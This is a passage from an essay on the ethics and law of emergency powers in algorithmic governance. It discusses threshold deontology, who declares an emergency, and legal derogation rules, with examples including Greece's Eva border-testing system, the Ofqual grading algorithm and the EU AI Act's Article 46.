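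None of these views makes a crisis a general reason to hand decisions to algorithms. They could justify a harsh measure without justifying a change in who chooses it. If a new disease required every school to close, parliament could vote for that in a day. Delegation is necessary only when people can't make the decisions fast enough or in large enough numbers. Eva met this condition because in peak season it processed forms from more than 40,000 households a day and had to choose whom to test within minutes of receiving each form. The decision to grey-list a country took effect a week later, so people had time to make it.

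### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Suppose a threshold deontologist says that a government may kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others, but not to save 999. One more life hardly seems enough to make a grave wrong permissible. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argues that any such number is arbitrary and that the theory has strange results. For example, someone could make a forbidden killing permissible by putting one more person in danger.

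Moore replies that a boundary can be vague without being arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but one stone isn't a heap and a million are. Similarly, we can be sure that fifty life-years don't justify sealing off the district and suspect that a million lives might, without knowing where the change occurs. This answers the complaint that there is no exact number, but it doesn't explain why enough deaths should override the limit when smaller numbers have no weight against it.

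A defender could say that smaller numbers do count. On this view, the residents' claim not to be sacrificed is very strong but finite, and each additional life at risk weighs against it. That removes the mystery but makes the theory resemble a form of consequentialism that treats killing as much worse than letting die.

The theory also needs a rule for cases above the threshold. If the limit disappeared once 1,000 lives were at stake, a government could kill 1,000 people to save 1,001. The threshold could instead rise with the number of victims, so that killing two people required saving 2,000. The limit would then still protect people during a crisis.

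Rule-consequentialists can justify exact thresholds more easily. Drivers and police need a definite speed limit, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 31 miles per hour. A legislature could likewise announce that emergency powers begin when hospitals are 95% full. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance would stop ministers from choosing one to suit what they had already decided to do.

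Uncertainty makes any threshold easier to manipulate. Officials usually have a forecast, such as a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths, rather than a known death toll. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether that counts as 1,000 deaths, as a small risk of far more, or as nothing certain enough to override a limit. If it counts as 1,000 deaths, and the threshold is 1,000, raising the estimated chance from 9% to 10% would be enough to allow officials to override the limit. Whoever controls the forecasting algorithm would then have a good deal of influence over when the limits applied.

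### Who declares the emergency?

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He later joined the Nazi party, but people who reject his politics can still see the danger he identified. Leaders who declare an emergency can gain power and money and silence critics, and a company that supplies emergency software gains a contract. If leaders can set the limits aside whenever they say enough is at stake, the limits restrain only leaders who would have behaved well anyway.

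Algorithms can make this abuse easier. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a coloured health code on their phones, and people with a red code could not travel or enter public places. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 people red without a medical reason. These people had money in rural banks that had frozen their deposits, and many had come to the city to protest. The software let officials confine hundreds of opponents within hours, without sending police to find them. The authorities later punished the officials involved.

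One argument for letting an algorithm declare the emergency is that it has no career to protect. A fixed trigger would have some value, particularly if parliament published it in advance. In Greece, an estimated infection rate of 0.5% among a country's travellers typically started a discussion about grey-listing that country. But people choose the trigger and supply the data, and a trigger designed for the last crisis may miss the next one. It could also cause false alarms. If hospitals filled up with flu patients every January, a rule based on occupied beds would declare an emergency every year.

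Emergency powers work better when the person who declares the emergency is not the one who gains the power. In the Roman republic these were usually different people, because a consul appointed a dictator to deal with the emergency. The dictator normally had to step down within six months. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed that emergency powers expire every two months unless the legislature renews them, and that each renewal require a larger majority than the last, up to 80%. A small minority could then end an emergency that had gone on too long.

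Leaders can also gain by denying that an emergency exists. A government that depends on tourism may prefer not to announce an outbreak during the tourist season. The worry about self-interest is therefore a reason to let people outside the government see the evidence, not to make emergencies impossible to declare. Outsiders could then challenge a false alarm or demand action when ministers delay.

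### Following the science

During the pandemic, British ministers often said they were following the science. In one sense this is a sensible promise, since it means ministers won't pretend an epidemic is over because an election is near, and will listen to people who know more than they do.

Scientific evidence alone doesn't justify a particular policy. On 1 July 2020, Spain let people from a list of countries enter freely, while Croatia required travellers from the same countries to show a negative test or go into quarantine. Both governments could see the same published figures. They may have differed in how many infections they would accept to allow tourism, or in how they judged the uncertainty, and those differences would have remained even if every scientist had agreed.

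Scientists did not all agree, either. Bastani and colleagues recall that in the early months people still disputed whether the virus spread through contaminated surfaces, how long patients stayed contagious and how reliable rapid tests were. When scientists disagree, a minister who claims to follow the science has usually chosen which scientists to follow. That choice may be good, but the minister should be able to defend it.

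Governments can also use an algorithm as cover. In August 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the algorithm had kept the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, as his education secretary had asked. This resembles what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, except that the government at first presented the system as suitable and blamed it only after it became unpopular.

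The Greek designers tried to avoid this. They chose methods they could explain to officials without technical training over more complicated ones, and showed them how uncertain each estimate was. Officials could see, for example, why Eva was allocating tests to travellers who didn't look especially risky, so they couldn't easily claim afterwards that the science had left them no choice.

### How law handles exceptions

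Human rights law addresses many of the same problems. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the Council of Europe what measures it has taken and when they end. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar clause, which also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially.

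Courts have drawn two tests from such clauses. A measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate, meaning that its harm isn't excessive compared with what it achieves. Ofqual's algorithm was not an emergency measure under the Convention, but it is still weak on necessity, because holding exams with pupils spaced apart might have avoided the need for it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government declared an emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Most of the judges who heard the case in the House of Lords in 2004 accepted that there was an emergency. They still ruled against the detentions, because British citizens could pose the same threat and the government had not thought it necessary to detain them. The government's judgement that there was an emergency therefore didn't settle which measures were allowed.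 An epidemic algorithm that confined only foreign residents would be open to the same objection, even if its forecasts were accurate.

Both treaties forbid torture and slavery in all circumstances, and neither ever lets a state punish people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them. A threshold deontologist who thinks torture might be right in an extreme case could still support an absolute legal ban, because officials who knew of an exception would convince themselves that it applied. Neither treaty lists a right to a human decision-maker. The law therefore supports limits on what governments do to people in a crisis more directly than it supports limits on who or what makes the decision.

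The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems meet certain standards before putting them into use, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A system like Eva would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers systems that assess the health risk posed by people entering a country. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise such a system for a limited period while the checks continue. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, the regulator must have "exceptional reasons" of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A cancelled exam season would probably not qualify.

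The exception postpones the checks, but the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system first and ask for permission without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, the authorities must stop immediately and discard the results, including any risk scores, although this can't undo an arrest that has already taken place.

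Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, before most of the rules it allows exceptions to. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, but only those in the first three sections of the relevant chapter. Article 46 is in the fifth, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as border control, and from 2 August 2028 to those in certain regulated products. Until December 2027, a government that wants to rush a border system into service will face few rules in this part of the Act that it would need an exception from.

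### After the emergency

Emergency measures often last longer than the danger that justified them, as in Walzer's own example. He thought Britain's supreme emergency had passed long before its bombing campaign reached its height, and that most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency no longer excused the bombing. By then Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews, and had stronger allies and other ways to fight.

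Expiry dates help, but legislatures can keep moving them. After the 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave investigators wider access to business records and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power repeatedly and let it lapse only in March 2020. Before then, the government used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

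Governments can also find new uses for a system built for a crisis. Singapore told residents that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace people who had been exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021, after most residents had joined, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except what it kept for the murder case.

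These cases don't show how often emergency systems persist, because the ones that end quietly attract less attention. Eva stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown. England's grading algorithm lasted four days. Millions of parents, pupils and teachers opposed it, and nobody needed it the following week. A system is more likely to survive when officials find it useful and the people it burdens are few or unpopular.

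Keeping a system adopted in a crisis isn't always bad. If Eva had continued to find nearly twice as many infections as random testing, ending it during a second tourist season would have been a mistake. A consequentialist could say that a government should judge a system by what it does now, whatever the reason for its adoption. But officials who adopted a system in a hurry probably skipped the usual consultation and testing. If they keep it, they should do that work afterwards and ask parliament to approve the system as a permanent measure, so that keeping it is a deliberate decision.

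Under the EU's amended AI Act, a high-risk system that a public authority starts using before the main requirements apply generally does not have to meet them until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. A government that adopted a border-screening algorithm during an epidemic in early 2027 could therefore still be using it more than three years later without having shown that it met the requirements.
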